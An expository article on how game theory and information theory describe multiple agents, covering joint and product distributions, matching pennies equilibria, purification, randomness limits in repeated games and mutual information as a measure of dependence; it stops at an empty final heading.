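# Matching pennies and independent strategies: how agents with competing goals act, coordinate and communicate

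## Games, joint distributions and bits

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what several decision-makers do. Information theory studies uncertainty and communication. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. Both fields apply when two agents act on the same environment. An observer who records both agents' actions many times can calculate how often each combination occurs. If the agents act independently, the frequency of each combination is the product of the frequencies of the two actions. If their actions are statistically dependent, information theory measures the dependence in bits. This measure is important in games such as matching pennies, where each player has a reason to stay unpredictable. In that game, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they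 differ.

### Agents, actions and policies

An agent is anything that selects actions, such as a person, a firm or a program. In their course notes *Game Theory Week 1*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham describe two drivers heading towards each other in a country without traffic rules. Each must pick left or right on their own. If both pick the same side, they pass safely and each gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise, each gets 0. A payoff is just a number for how good the result is for that agent.

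A state is whatever may vary in the environment before the agents act, such as fog or a road sign. An agent's policy gives the probability of each of its actions in each situation. The drivers' game has no state and the drivers meet only once, so a driver's policy is one number, the probability of picking left. Game theorists call such a policy a mixed strategy, or a pure strategy if it puts all the probability on one action.

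Now suppose that each driver picks left half the time. That leaves open how the two choices go together:

| First driver, second driver | Always agree | Never agree | Choose independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| left, right | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| right, left | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| right, right | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| average payoff to each | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each column is a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the agents' actions. Adding up the rows in which the first driver goes left gives that driver's marginal probability of going left, which is 1/2 in every column. Someone who watched only one driver could not tell the three kinds of traffic apart. The columns differ in the conditional probability that the second driver goes left given that the first did, which is the joint probability divided by the marginal. It is 1, 0 and 1/2, respectively.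 Only the last column is a product distribution, in which every joint probability equals the product of the two drivers' marginal probabilities.

Frequent agreement is weak evidence of dependence. If two drivers each go left 90% of the time, independently of each other, they agree 82% of the time (81% both left, 1% both right).

Two separate policies take two numbers to specify, while a joint distribution over the four combinations takes three. The extra number describes the dependence between the actions. For ten drivers, separate policies take 10 numbers and a joint distribution takes 1,023, which is one reason people would like the product form to be true.

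### Best responses and equilibrium

*Multiagent Reasoning*, a textbook chapter of 2022, gives an agent's expected payoff from a set of policies as

U_i(π) = Σ_a R_i(a) · π₁(a₁) · π₂(a₂)

for two agents. For every joint action a, one takes agent i's payoff R_i(a), multiplies it by the probability that each agent plays its part, and adds up the results. It is easy to read past the multiplication. It puts independence into the definition of expected payoff before anyone has asked whether the agents are in fact independent. Later in the chapter, where agents may follow correlated recommendations, the product gives way to one distribution over joint actions, which in general nobody can take apart into individual policies.

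A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, holding the other agents' policies fixed. If the other driver goes left with probability q, then going left has expected payoff q and going right has expected payoff 1 − q. So left is the best response when q is above 1/2, right is the best response when q is below 1/2, and every policy is a best response when q is exactly 1/2.

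A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently played policies in which each policy is a best response to the others, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own. The drivers' game has three equilibria: both always go left, both always go right, or both toss a fair coin. In the coin-tossing equilibrium they crash half the time, but neither driver can do better by changing only their own policy. Every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium, though it may require agents to randomise.

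In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. *Multiagent Reasoning* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where both players choose uniformly at random in equilibrium. If one player deviates, their expected payoff is still zero, because every action wins, loses and draws a third of the time against a uniform opponent. The chapter's claim that any deviation would lower the deviator's expected payoff is therefore too strong, since equilibrium requires only that deviating doesn't raise it.

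### Different goals, independent choice, private information

Agents with different goals don't have to act independently, and agents who act independently can still know something about each other.

Goals are a matter of payoffs. The drivers want the same thing, which makes theirs a pure coordination game, and Jackson and colleagues place zero-sum games at the other end of the spectrum. To get from one end to the other, replace the second driver with a road-blocker who wins 1 from the first driver when their sides differ and loses 1 when they match. The payoffs are now those of matching pennies. The table's three columns, however, are all still possible as descriptions of what the two might do. If both happened to obey the same radio broadcast, their actions would be perfectly dependent and their goals perfectly opposed. (One of them would soon have a reason to stop obeying, but that takes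 an argument about incentives. The definitions alone don't settle it.)

Independence is a property of the joint distribution of actions, and agents can act independently even when they know a great deal about each other. A driver may know for certain that the other driver chooses an action by tossing a fair coin. The first driver then knows the other's policy completely but has no information about which action the coin will select. Nash equilibrium assumes something similar, in that each agent does as well as it can against the others' policies without seeing the results of their random choices.

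Private information is what one agent has observed and another has not. *Coordination with independent private values* (Kuzmics, 2014) studies a case similar to that of the drivers, in which two pedestrians must choose a side on which to pass and neither can see the other's values. "Always pass on the left" and "always pass on the right" are equilibria in every version of the game. Some versions have further equilibria in which the pedestrians bump into each other with positive probability, although both would like to get past. "Independent" in the title means that one pedestrian's values carry no information about the other's. If each acts on their own values alone, their actions are independent too.

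Shared information can correlate two agents' actions even if they never communicate. Suppose the two drivers have never met but grew up in the same country, and each drives on the side they learned as a child. For an onlooker who doesn't know which country it was, and thinks left and right equally likely, the joint distribution is the one in the "always agree" column, which is not a product distribution. Once the onlooker learns the country, each driver's action is certain and the joint distribution becomes a trivial product. Whether two agents count as independent can therefore depend on what else one holds fixed.

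### Uncertainty and dependence in bits

The entropy of a random choice X is its average uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. A coin that lands heads with probability p has entropy h(p), which is 0.811 bits at p = 1/4 and zero at p = 0 or 1, where the outcome is certain. Two independent fair coins have 2 bits in total, while two fair coins glued together so that they always match have 1. *Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 1991), the standard textbook, explains entropy using the game of twenty questions. For example, four outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, and a player who asks about them in order from most to least likely needs 1.75 yes-or-no questions on average. In general, the lowest possible average number of questions lies between the entropy and the entropy plus one.

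Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. Suppose the first driver chooses a side by tossing a fair coin, and the second glimpses that choice and copies it with probability 3/4. To someone who has seen neither car, the second driver is equally likely to be on either side. Someone who has seen the first car knows the second will be on the same side with probability 3/4, so the conditional entropy is h(1/4), or 0.811 bits.

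Learning Y cannot increase the uncertainty about X on average, but a particular value of Y can, as new evidence sometimes does in court. In an example from Cover and Thomas, X starts with 0.544 bits of uncertainty. One value of Y, which occurs three times in four, removes all of it, while the other raises it to 1 bit, so the average falls to 0.25 bits.

Mutual information is the drop from the one uncertainty to the other:

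I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

For the copying driver, the mutual information is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so each driver's side carries the same amount of information about the other's. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

When both drivers go left half the time and agree with probability m, the mutual information between their actions is 1 − h(m). This is 0 bits for the independent drivers and 1 bit for those who always agree, but also 1 bit for those who never agree and so crash every time. Mutual information measures how well one action predicts the other, regardless of the payoffs.

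Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes with a code designed for q when the true distribution is p. Cover and Thomas calculate it for a fair coin and a coin with a 1/4 chance of heads. Describing the fair coin with a code designed for the biased one takes 0.2075 extra bits per toss, and describing the biased coin with a code designed for the fair one takes 0.1887. Divergence is zero only when the distributions are the same, but it is not a distance in the ordinary sense because it can differ between the two directions.

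Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the joint distribution from the product of its marginals. The copying driver's 0.189 bits are the same quantity as the earlier 0.1887, because the only mistake in assuming independence there is to expect agreement half the time when it happens three times in four. Mutual information is therefore the average number of extra bits per meeting needed to record two agents' actions when they are wrongly treated as independent.

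If two drivers always agree, wrongly treating their choices as independent gives a divergence of 1 bit per encounter. Under that assumption, ten agreements in a row would have a probability of 1 in 1,024. The opposite mistake, being certain that independent drivers always agree, gives an infinite divergence, because a single crash has probability zero in that model.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the average mutual information between X and Y once Z is known. Knowing Z can remove dependence. For the drivers who grew up in the same country, the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0 once the country is known. Knowing Z can also create dependence. If two drivers choose sides by tossing separate fair coins, their actions share 0 bits. Once Z, a report of whether they crashed, is known, either driver's side determines the other's, and their actions share 1 bit. In Cover and Thomas's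 version, Z is the sum of two fair coins (here, the number of drivers on the left), and the result is half a bit because half the time the sum is 0 or 2, which already determines both coins. An analyst who looked only at accident reports would find the drivers perfectly dependent, but would be wrong to infer that they had coordinated.

### What a shared signal can do

One general result about these quantities bears directly on agents. Suppose X influences Y, and Y influences Z, with no other connection between X and Z. The data processing inequality then holds:

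I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Z depends on X only through Y, so any information Z carries about X was already in Y. For example, a lookout sees the first driver's side and reports it correctly three times in four, and the second driver follows the report three times in four. The report carries 0.189 bits about the first driver's side. The second driver's action carries only about 0.046 bits, because the two drivers now agree with probability 5/8. No way of responding to the report could raise this above 0.189 bits.

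The same inequality applies to common randomness, a random signal that both agents can use but neither chose. If such a signal is the only link between the drivers, the mutual information between their actions cannot exceed the signal's entropy. This limit is 1 bit for a shared fair coin and 0.469 bits for a beacon that lights up on one day in ten.

The drivers don't need any of this. If both always keep left, they never crash, their actions have no entropy, and the mutual information between them is zero. This fixed convention is a product distribution, and it earns the full payoff. It is no longer good enough once somebody gains by predicting the drivers. They then have to vary which side they take while still choosing the same one, and independent coin tosses match only half the time. When can a joint distribution be treated as several agents' separate policies, and when it departs from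 that, how much payoff is lost and how many shared bits are needed?

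## Matching pennies: one environment, two opposed goals

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which one agent gains by predicting another. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly choose heads or tails, then show their coins at the same moment. Even wins if the coins match, Odd wins if they differ, and the loser pays the winner 1. Each cell of the table gives Even's payoff first, then Odd's.

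| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Even plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

There are four combinations of actions, but the players care only about whether the coins match. If they match in a fraction m of the rounds, Even earns 2m − 1 per round on average and Odd earns 1 − 2m. The game is zero-sum, so the players have nothing to negotiate about. Neither player controls m alone.

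*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the game as an environment in which several policies act at once. Each agent's subjective environment includes both the rules of the game and the other agent's policy. Suppose both players always play heads. Even wins every round, so "always heads" is an optimal policy in Even's subjective environment and the worst possible policy in Odd's.

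### Why fixed actions don't last

If both players play heads, Odd would do better to switch to tails. Even would then do better to switch to tails too, after which Odd would do better to switch back to heads, and then so would Even. Every combination of actions has a loser, who could have won by turning over their own coin. So no pair of fixed actions is a Nash equilibrium.

Thinking harder doesn't help. *Partially Observable Multiagent Reasoning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates this with a penalty kick in soccer, where the kicker wants a goal and the goalkeeper wants to prevent one. The probability of a goal depends on which way each of them goes:

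| | Goalkeeper jumps left | Goalkeeper jumps right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker kicks left | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Kicker kicks right | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the kicker kicks right because it looks better on the whole, the goalkeeper should jump left. But then the kicker should kick left, so the goalkeeper should jump right, which makes kicking right better again. The kicker could stop after a fixed number of steps, but then his choice depends on an arbitrary number, and a goalkeeper who knows it can think one step further.

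### The fair coin is the only equilibrium

Let Even play heads with probability p and Odd play heads with probability q, independently of each other. Even's expected payoff is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and Odd's is the same number with the opposite sign. Heads earns Even 2q − 1 and tails earns 1 − 2q. Even is willing to mix the two only if they earn the same, which requires q = 1/2. By the same reasoning, Odd is willing to mix only if p = 1/2. If both players toss fair coins, neither can gain by changing policy, because everything earns zero against a fair coin. So this pair of policies is an equilibrium.

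No other equilibrium exists. Suppose q were above 1/2 in equilibrium. Even would earn strictly more from heads than from tails, so Even would always play heads. Odd's only best response would then be to always play tails, which makes q zero and contradicts the assumption. If q were below 1/2, Even would always play tails, Odd would always play heads, and q would be 1, which is also a contradiction. So q must be 1/2. If p were above 1/2, Odd would always play tails, and if p were below 1/2, Odd would always play heads. Both cases contradict q = 1/2, so p must also be 1/2.

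The penalty kick works the same way, with less tidy numbers. A kicker who shoots right with probability 0.4 scores with probability 0.48 whichever way the goalkeeper jumps. If the goalkeeper jumps right with probability 0.3, the kicker's chance of scoring is also 0.48, whichever way the kicker shoots.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has a further attraction, which follows from a theorem that von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. In the notation of MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem*, A is the table of the first player's payoffs, X and Y are the two players' mixed strategies, and

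max_X min_Y XᵀAY = min_Y max_X XᵀAY = v

On the left, the first player commits to a mix and the opponent gives the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits and the first player replies. Committing first is a disadvantage with fixed actions, since an Even who announces an action loses 1, while an Even who hears Odd's action wins 1. The disadvantage disappears when the players can commit to mixes instead. The value of the game, v, is zero in matching pennies.

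If Even plays heads with probability p, the highest expected payoff Even can guarantee is −|2p − 1|, because Odd can always play the side that Even plays less often. Against that reply, Even loses an average of 0.2 per round at p = 0.6 and 0.5 at p = 0.75. Only p = 1/2 protects Even from an expected loss. The same goes for Odd, since Even can always play the side that Odd favours.

The fair coin protects Even against an opponent who knows Even's policy, but not against one who knows how the coin landed. If Odd sees Even's coin correctly three times in four and plays the opposite of what they saw, Odd wins 0.5 per round on average. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the players choose independently. Tossing a fair coin also earns zero on average against any opponent who chooses independently, so it doesn't exploit even one who always plays heads.

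### A bigger prize for heads

Now suppose that Even gets x instead of 1 for matching on heads, while Odd still loses only 1. (Somebody outside the game pays the difference, so the game is no longer zero-sum unless x = 1.) Heads earns Even xq − (1 − q) and tails earns (1 − q) − q. For Even to be indifferent, the two must be equal:

xq − (1 − q) = (1 − q) − q, so q = 2/(x + 3)

With x = 5, Odd plays heads with probability 1/4. Odd's payoffs haven't changed, so Odd is still indifferent only when p = 1/2, and Even still plays heads half the time. The earlier proof of uniqueness also holds for any x above −1.

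This looks backwards. Even gets the bigger prize, and Odd is the one who changes policy. But consider what would happen if Odd kept tossing a fair coin when x = 5. Heads would earn Even 2 per round on average and tails would earn nothing, so Even would always play heads, and Odd would then want to play tails every time. Even is willing to mix only if Odd plays heads so rarely that the big prize and the small chance of winning it balance out. In equilibrium, each player's probabilities have to make the other player indifferent, so they depend on the other player's payoffs. (Real people tend to go for the bigger prize.)

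With x = 5, the coins still match half the time, but they match on heads in only 1/8 of the rounds and on tails in 3/8. Even earns 1/2 per round on average. In general, Even earns (x − 1)/(x + 3) per round, which stays below 1 however large the prize. If Even stood to win 1,000 for matching on heads, Odd would play heads about once in 500 rounds, and Even would earn slightly less than 1 per round.

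The minimax guarantee doesn't carry over to this game. At p = 1/2 and x = 5, Even earns 1/2 if Odd plays heads a quarter of the time, but nothing if Odd always plays tails. If Even played heads with probability 1/4 instead, Even would earn 1/2 whatever Odd did. Odd could likewise secure the equilibrium payoff of zero by tossing a fair coin. Each player therefore has a safe mix that guarantees the equilibrium payoff. The two safe mixes don't form an equilibrium, because against Odd's fair coin Even would rather play heads every time and earn 2. Still, it isn't obvious why anyone would choose the equilibrium mix over the safe one.

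### Why would an indifferent player toss a coin?

In the ordinary game, if Odd tosses a fair coin, Even earns zero on average from heads, tails or any mixture of them. Tossing a fair coin is therefore a best response for Even, as equilibrium requires, but it is puzzling why Even would choose it when every other strategy does equally well.

According to *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a player chooses a particular mix so that the other player can't exploit a deviation from it. This reasoning is convincing for a long zero-sum game, or against an opponent who may have found out the player's policy. It is less convincing for a single round between strangers, where neither player can exploit a deviation. In the asymmetric game, it leads to the wrong mix, because the mix that protects Even is 1/4 and the equilibrium mix is 1/2.

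Perhaps a mix describes something other than a person tossing a coin. The summary of a Yale lecture, Open Yale Courses' *Mixed strategies in baseball, dating and paying your taxes*, also allows it to stand for the opponent's belief, or for the proportions of a population who play each action. The population version is the closest to real randomising, and Osborne (2004) points out in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* that the two are equivalent as descriptions of a steady state. If Odd meets a new opponent in every round, from a crowd in which half the people always play heads and half always play tails, Odd faces the same odds as against one person with a fair coin, as long as Odd can't recognise anyone.

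Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, offered a different rationale, which game theorists now call purification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, he did not object to the idea that players let a randomising device choose for them, but he wanted to explain why indifferent players would use exactly the equilibrium probabilities. He argued that players are never quite indifferent, because each has small private reasons to prefer one action.

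For example, suppose Even gets a small bonus for playing heads, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1, and only Even knows how large it is today. Odd has the same kind of bonus, drawn independently. In equilibrium, each player plays heads if their own bonus is above a certain cut-off and tails otherwise. At the cut-off, the bonus exactly offsets the expected loss from playing heads instead of tails, given how often the other player plays each. Even's cut-off is about 0.0487 and Odd's is about 0.0512, so Even plays heads 51.3% of the time and Odd 48.8%. If the largest possible bonus is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the figures are 50.1% and 49.9%. Neither player randomizes, and each almost always has a strict preference, but neither can tell what the other will do. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* gives the general result that almost all mixed equilibria are limits of cut-off equilibria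 like this one as the private disturbances shrink to zero.

This only moves the randomness from the coin to the bonuses, which have to be private, independent between the players and, in a repeated game, new in every round. A player whose bonus always strongly favoured heads would keep playing heads, and the opponent would soon notice. If both players' bonuses depended on the weather, their actions would be correlated. Later work still relies on independence. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) extend the idea to games with several moves, assuming shocks that are independent across players and across all the points at which the game can end.

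A mixed strategy can also be read as the opponent's uncertainty about what a player will do. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) allow for this in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, where they describe a mixed equilibrium as a steady state in which players either follow probabilistic rules or are unsure about their opponents. On this reading, "Even plays heads with probability 1/2" means that Odd considers heads and tails equally likely, though Even may already have settled on heads. This removes the puzzle about coin-tossing, but also most of the prediction, because any pair of actions is compatible with these beliefs, including heads from both players in every round. After losing twenty rounds in a row that way, Odd should no longer consider heads and tails equally likely. Uncertainty is a reasonable account of one meeting between strangers, but in a long series the actions themselves have to be hard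 to predict, whatever produces them.

### Randomness as a limited resource

A player who tosses a fair coin in each of n rounds uses n random bits. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, asked what happens to players who have fewer.

Suppose Odd has only (1 − γ)n coin tosses for n rounds, where γ is the missing fraction. Odd's policy then has at most 2^((1−γ)n) possible versions, one for each way the tosses can come out. If Even knows the policy but not the tosses, it can list all the versions. In each round, Even plays the side that most of the remaining versions would play next, sees what Odd actually does, and crosses out the versions that would have done something else. If nearly all the versions agree, Even will very probably win the round. If half the versions would play each side, Even may well lose the round, but it can cross out half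 the list, and Odd has used up one bit of randomness.

To prove that this always works, Budinich and Fortnow track Even's total winnings minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of versions left. If a fraction r of the versions agree on the more popular side, Even's expected winnings in that round are 2r − 1, and the logarithm falls by the entropy h(r) on average. Since 2r − 1 + h(r) is at least 1 for every r between 1/2 and 1, the difference rises by at least 1 per round on average. It starts at −(1 − γ)n, so on average it ends at γn or more. Even therefore wins at least γ per round on average.

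So if either player is short of coins, the repeated game has no exact equilibrium. It may have an approximate one, called a γ-equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than γ per round by changing policy. Budinich and Fortnow show that a γ-equilibrium exists if and only if both players have (1 − γ)n coins. For example, with 90 coins each for 100 rounds, both players can toss a coin in each of the first 90 rounds, after which Even always plays heads and Odd alternates between heads and tails. Either player could gain 0.1 per round over the whole game by switching to a policy that wins all of the last ten rounds.

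In an endless game, a finite number of tosses can be enough if later rounds count for less. If each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, 44 tosses ensure that no player can gain more than 0.1 in total by changing policy.

In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) proved the same bound for entropy rather than coins, so it also covers players who use biased coins. Biasing the coin is a poor way to use less randomness. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.811 bits of entropy, only 0.189 less than a fair coin, but an opponent can win 0.5 per round against it. A player who tosses a fair coin in 81.1% of the rounds and plays a fixed action in the rest uses the same average entropy and loses only 0.189 per round.

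A player's randomness can also leak to her opponent. In *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, Valizadeh and Gohari (2017) consider a player, Alice, who can base her actions only on a random source and the history of play, while her opponent, Bob, sees an imperfect copy of the source. They prove that the payoff Alice can secure in a long game depends on the conditional entropy of the source given Bob's copy. Suppose they play matching pennies, the source is a fair coin, and Bob's copy is right three times in four. If Alice plays each toss as it comes, she loses 0.5 per round. If she instead collects a block of tosses and hashes them (scrambles them into a shorter string), Bob knows almost nothing about the result, and she can base her next block of actions on it. This reduces her loss to 0.189 per round, which is also the number of bits per toss that leak to Bob, and knowing what Bob saw wouldn't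 reduce it further.

This need for randomness is largely peculiar to opposed goals. Hubáček and colleagues show that in any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires randomness, the number of random bits has to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They contrast this with a game in which the players can choose heads or tails, cooperate for 3 each, or punish each other. In one equilibrium, both cooperate until the last round and then each toss a coin. A player who betrays the other gains 3 once but loses at least as much from being punished for the rest of the game, so one coin toss each is enough even for a million rounds. However, they also give a game that isn't zero-sum and still needs n random bits for n rounds. No equilibrium of its single round gives a player more than the opponent could hold them to anyway, so neither player can deter the other by threatening a lower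 payoff.

All of this assumes that Even can work through 2^((1−γ)n) versions of Odd's policy, which is impractical for even a few hundred coins. Budinich and Fortnow therefore consider players limited to polynomial time, whose computing time can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. These players can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no polynomial-time program can distinguish from coin tosses. For any δ above zero and large enough n, n^δ random bits are enough for an equilibrium in which no player can gain more than a vanishingly small amount by changing strategy. If δ = 1/2 and a million rounds count as large enough, each player needs about 1,000 random bits instead of a million.

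But such equilibria exist if and only if one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-time program can reliably invert. Much of cryptography relies on them, but nobody has proved that they exist. Hubáček and colleagues show that if one-way functions don't exist, a polynomial-time player can beat any opponent whose number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The player's guaranteed gain may shrink as the game gets longer, though, and the paper leaves open whether an efficient player could always win a constant amount per round.

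Computing time can also substitute for randomness. Under a further assumption about which problems are hard to compute, Budinich and Fortnow show that one player needs only a number of random bits proportional to log n. The opponent's computing time must stay within a fixed power of n, and the player with few random bits must be allowed a higher power.

Pseudorandom play is unpredictable only to opponents with limited computing power. A million actions generated from a 1,000-bit seed contain at most 1,000 bits of entropy, so an opponent with unlimited time could lose at most 1,000 more rounds than it won before it could predict the rest. The players' seeds must also be independent. If Even and Odd ran the same program from the same seed, each player's actions would pass every efficient test of randomness, but their coins would match in every round.

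## When a joint distribution splits into individual policies

The equilibrium argument for matching pennies multiplied Even's probability of heads by Odd's to get the probability of both. That step is correct only if the two choices are independent. More generally, a joint distribution splits into one policy per agent if

p(a₁,a₂|s) = p(a₁|s) · p(a₂|s)

for every state s and every pair of actions. The two factors on the right are then the agents' policies. If the equation fails for even one pair of actions, no two separate policies can reproduce the joint distribution in that state.

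Researchers who train several agents at once often write the joint policy as a product of individual policies. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Movable Antenna-aided Cell-Free Massive MIMO Systems* (2026), a paper on radio networks whose antennas can move, does this with policies that each depend on one agent's observation. When training changes the policies, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new joint policies is then the sum of the agents' separate divergences. For example, if five agents' policies each diverge from their old versions by 0.01 bits, the joint policy diverges by 0.05 bits.

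### Tests for independence

With two actions each, a single comparison is enough:

p(HH) · p(TT) = p(HT) · p(TH)

The first letter is Even's action and the second is Odd's. Rearranged, the equation becomes p(HH)/p(HT) = p(TH)/p(TT), so the odds that Odd plays heads are the same whether Even plays heads or tails.

*On the Symmetry of Evidential Support* (Molnar, 2026) gives several equivalent tests for whether the actions are independent: the rows of the joint probability table are multiples of each other (the table has rank one), the covariance of the actions is zero, or their mutual information is zero.

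Suppose Even plays heads 70% of the time and Odd, independently, 60%. The probabilities of HH, HT, TH and TT are then 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12, so p(HH)p(TT) and p(HT)p(TH) both equal 0.0504. Adding 0.05 to HH and TT and subtracting 0.05 from HT and TH leaves each player's frequency of heads unchanged, but the products become 0.0799 and 0.0299. They differ by exactly the 0.05 added to p(HH), and Molnar proves that this holds in general.

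Once the marginals are fixed, that one number determines the whole table. Here it can range from −0.12 to 0.18, because no probability can be negative. Its sign shows whether the players tend to match or differ, which mutual information can't show.

With more than two actions, every two-by-two block of the table has to pass the test. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors. In a third of the rounds both play scissors, and in the rest each independently tosses a coin to choose rock or paper. The block for rock and paper passes, but the block for rock and scissors fails, and the mutual information between their actions is 0.918 bits. Someone who deleted the scissors rounds would find no dependence.

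In each state, a joint distribution for n agents with m actions each takes mⁿ − 1 numbers to specify, while separate policies take n(m − 1) in total. For three people playing rock-paper-scissors, the counts are 26 and 6.

The joint distributions of two coins fill a tetrahedron, with one corner for each combination of actions. The product distributions, in which the coins are independent, form a curved surface inside it called a Segre variety. *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria* (2022) identifies Nash equilibria as the correlated equilibria that lie on this surface. A surface has no volume, so a point picked at random from the tetrahedron will almost certainly miss it. Exact independence therefore needs an explanation, such as two people using separate coins in separate rooms.

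### The nearest pair of separate policies

If a joint distribution p doesn't split, one can still look for the two separate policies q₁ and q₂ that come closest to it. For any pair of policies,

D(p‖q₁q₂) = I(A₁;A₂) + D(p₁‖q₁) + D(p₂‖q₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the marginals of p. To derive this, write the ratio p/(q₁q₂) as p/(p₁p₂) times p₁/q₁ times p₂/q₂, take logarithms and average over p. The choice of policies has no effect on the mutual information, and the other two terms are zero only if q₁ = p₁ and q₂ = p₂. So the nearest product distribution is the product of the marginals, and its distance from p is the mutual information. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) calls this product the split distribution.

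Physicists make a similar replacement in mean field theory, where they approximate interacting particles as independent. *Information Theory*, a paper on game theory and statistical physics, uses the same product distributions to describe both particles and players.

The nearest independent policies may not be good ones. Suppose two drivers use a shared fair coin to choose a side, so they always take the same one. The nearest product distribution gives each driver a separate fair coin, and they crash half the time. Always going left would earn both drivers the full payoff, but its divergence is infinite because it gives probability zero to both going right, which happens half the time under the shared coin.

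Measuring D(q₁q₂‖p) instead reverses the result. "Both always go left" is 1 bit from p, and the separate coins are infinitely far from it because they produce crashes that p rules out. Anyone replacing a joint distribution with separate policies should therefore first decide whether to preserve how often each agent takes each action or to avoid combinations that never occurred.

### One family of joint distributions

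Matching pennies has a simple family of joint distributions in which both players' coins stay fair and only the dependence varies:

p(HH) = p(TT) = (1 + c)/4 and p(HT) = p(TH) = (1 − c)/4

Each player plays heads with probability (1 + c)/4 + (1 − c)/4 = 1/2, whatever c is. The coins match with probability (1 + c)/2 and differ with probability (1 − c)/2, so Even's expected payoff is the difference, c, and Odd's is −c.

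As with the drivers, the mutual information is 1 bit minus the entropy of whether the two choices match. In terms of c, it is

I(A₁;A₂) = 1 − h((1 + c)/2)

| c | Probability of a match | Even's expected payoff | Mutual information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.189 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.189 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.714 |
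| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For small c, the mutual information is about 0.72c² bits, so it shrinks much faster than the payoff. A hundredth of a bit per round is enough for Even to win 0.12 per round.

Different arrangements can produce c = 0.5. Even might glimpse Odd's coin and match it three times in four. Both players might follow a shared coin in half the rounds and toss their own coins in the rest. Or they might have no contact but happen to lean the same way each day, both playing heads with probability 0.854 on half the days and 0.146 on the others. In every case, HH and TT each have probability 3/8, and HT and TH each have probability 1/8. We therefore can't tell these arrangements apart from a record that lists only how often each combination occurred, however long it is.

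### Mixtures of independent play

The leaning players act independently on any single day. The dependence appears only when someone pools the days. Suppose that with probability w Even and Odd play heads with probabilities x and y, and otherwise with probabilities x′ and y′. In the pooled record, p(HH) exceeds the product of the marginals by

w(1 − w)(x − x′)(y − y′)

This product is zero only if there is just one kind of day, or if at least one player has the same policy on both kinds. For the leaning players, it is 1/2 · 1/2 · 0.708 · 0.708, or about 0.125, which is the gap between 3/8 and 1/4.

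*On the dimensions of correlated equilibrium polytopes of generic games* (Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal, 2026) uses the fact that, for any number of players and actions, the average of two different product distributions is a product only if the two differ in just one player's policy. In the tetrahedron, this means that a straight line between two points on the curved surface usually leaves the surface.

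The same problem arises in survey data. *Likelihood Geometry* (2013) gives an example in which a table of men's answers to two questions is added to a table of women's answers. Each table has rank one, so the two answers are independent among men and among women. But the combined table has rank two, so they are dependent in the whole group.

Time can have the same effect as sex does in the survey. Suppose Even and Odd sit in separate rooms for 100 rounds, and each happens to play heads 80% of the time in the first 50 rounds and 20% of the time in the last 50. They choose independently in every round, but over all 100 rounds the expected share of matches is 68% and the mutual information is about 0.1 bits. If both players are learning, tiring or getting bored on the same schedule, a long record of their play will tend to look coordinated.

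When more than two product distributions are mixed, the correlations that mixing introduces can cancel out, leaving another product distribution. For example, if the players lean towards heads or tails independently and all four combinations of leanings are equally common, the pooled record is a product. This is why the two pedestrians with independent private values could act on those values without correlating their actions.

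*Coordination in Noncooperative Multiplayer Matrix Games via Reduced Rank Correlated Equilibria* (2024) defines the rank of a table as the smallest number of product terms that add up to it. When the rank is above one, a hidden cause that accounts for all the dependence must therefore have at least that many possible values. For two coins, two values are always enough.

### Independent given what?

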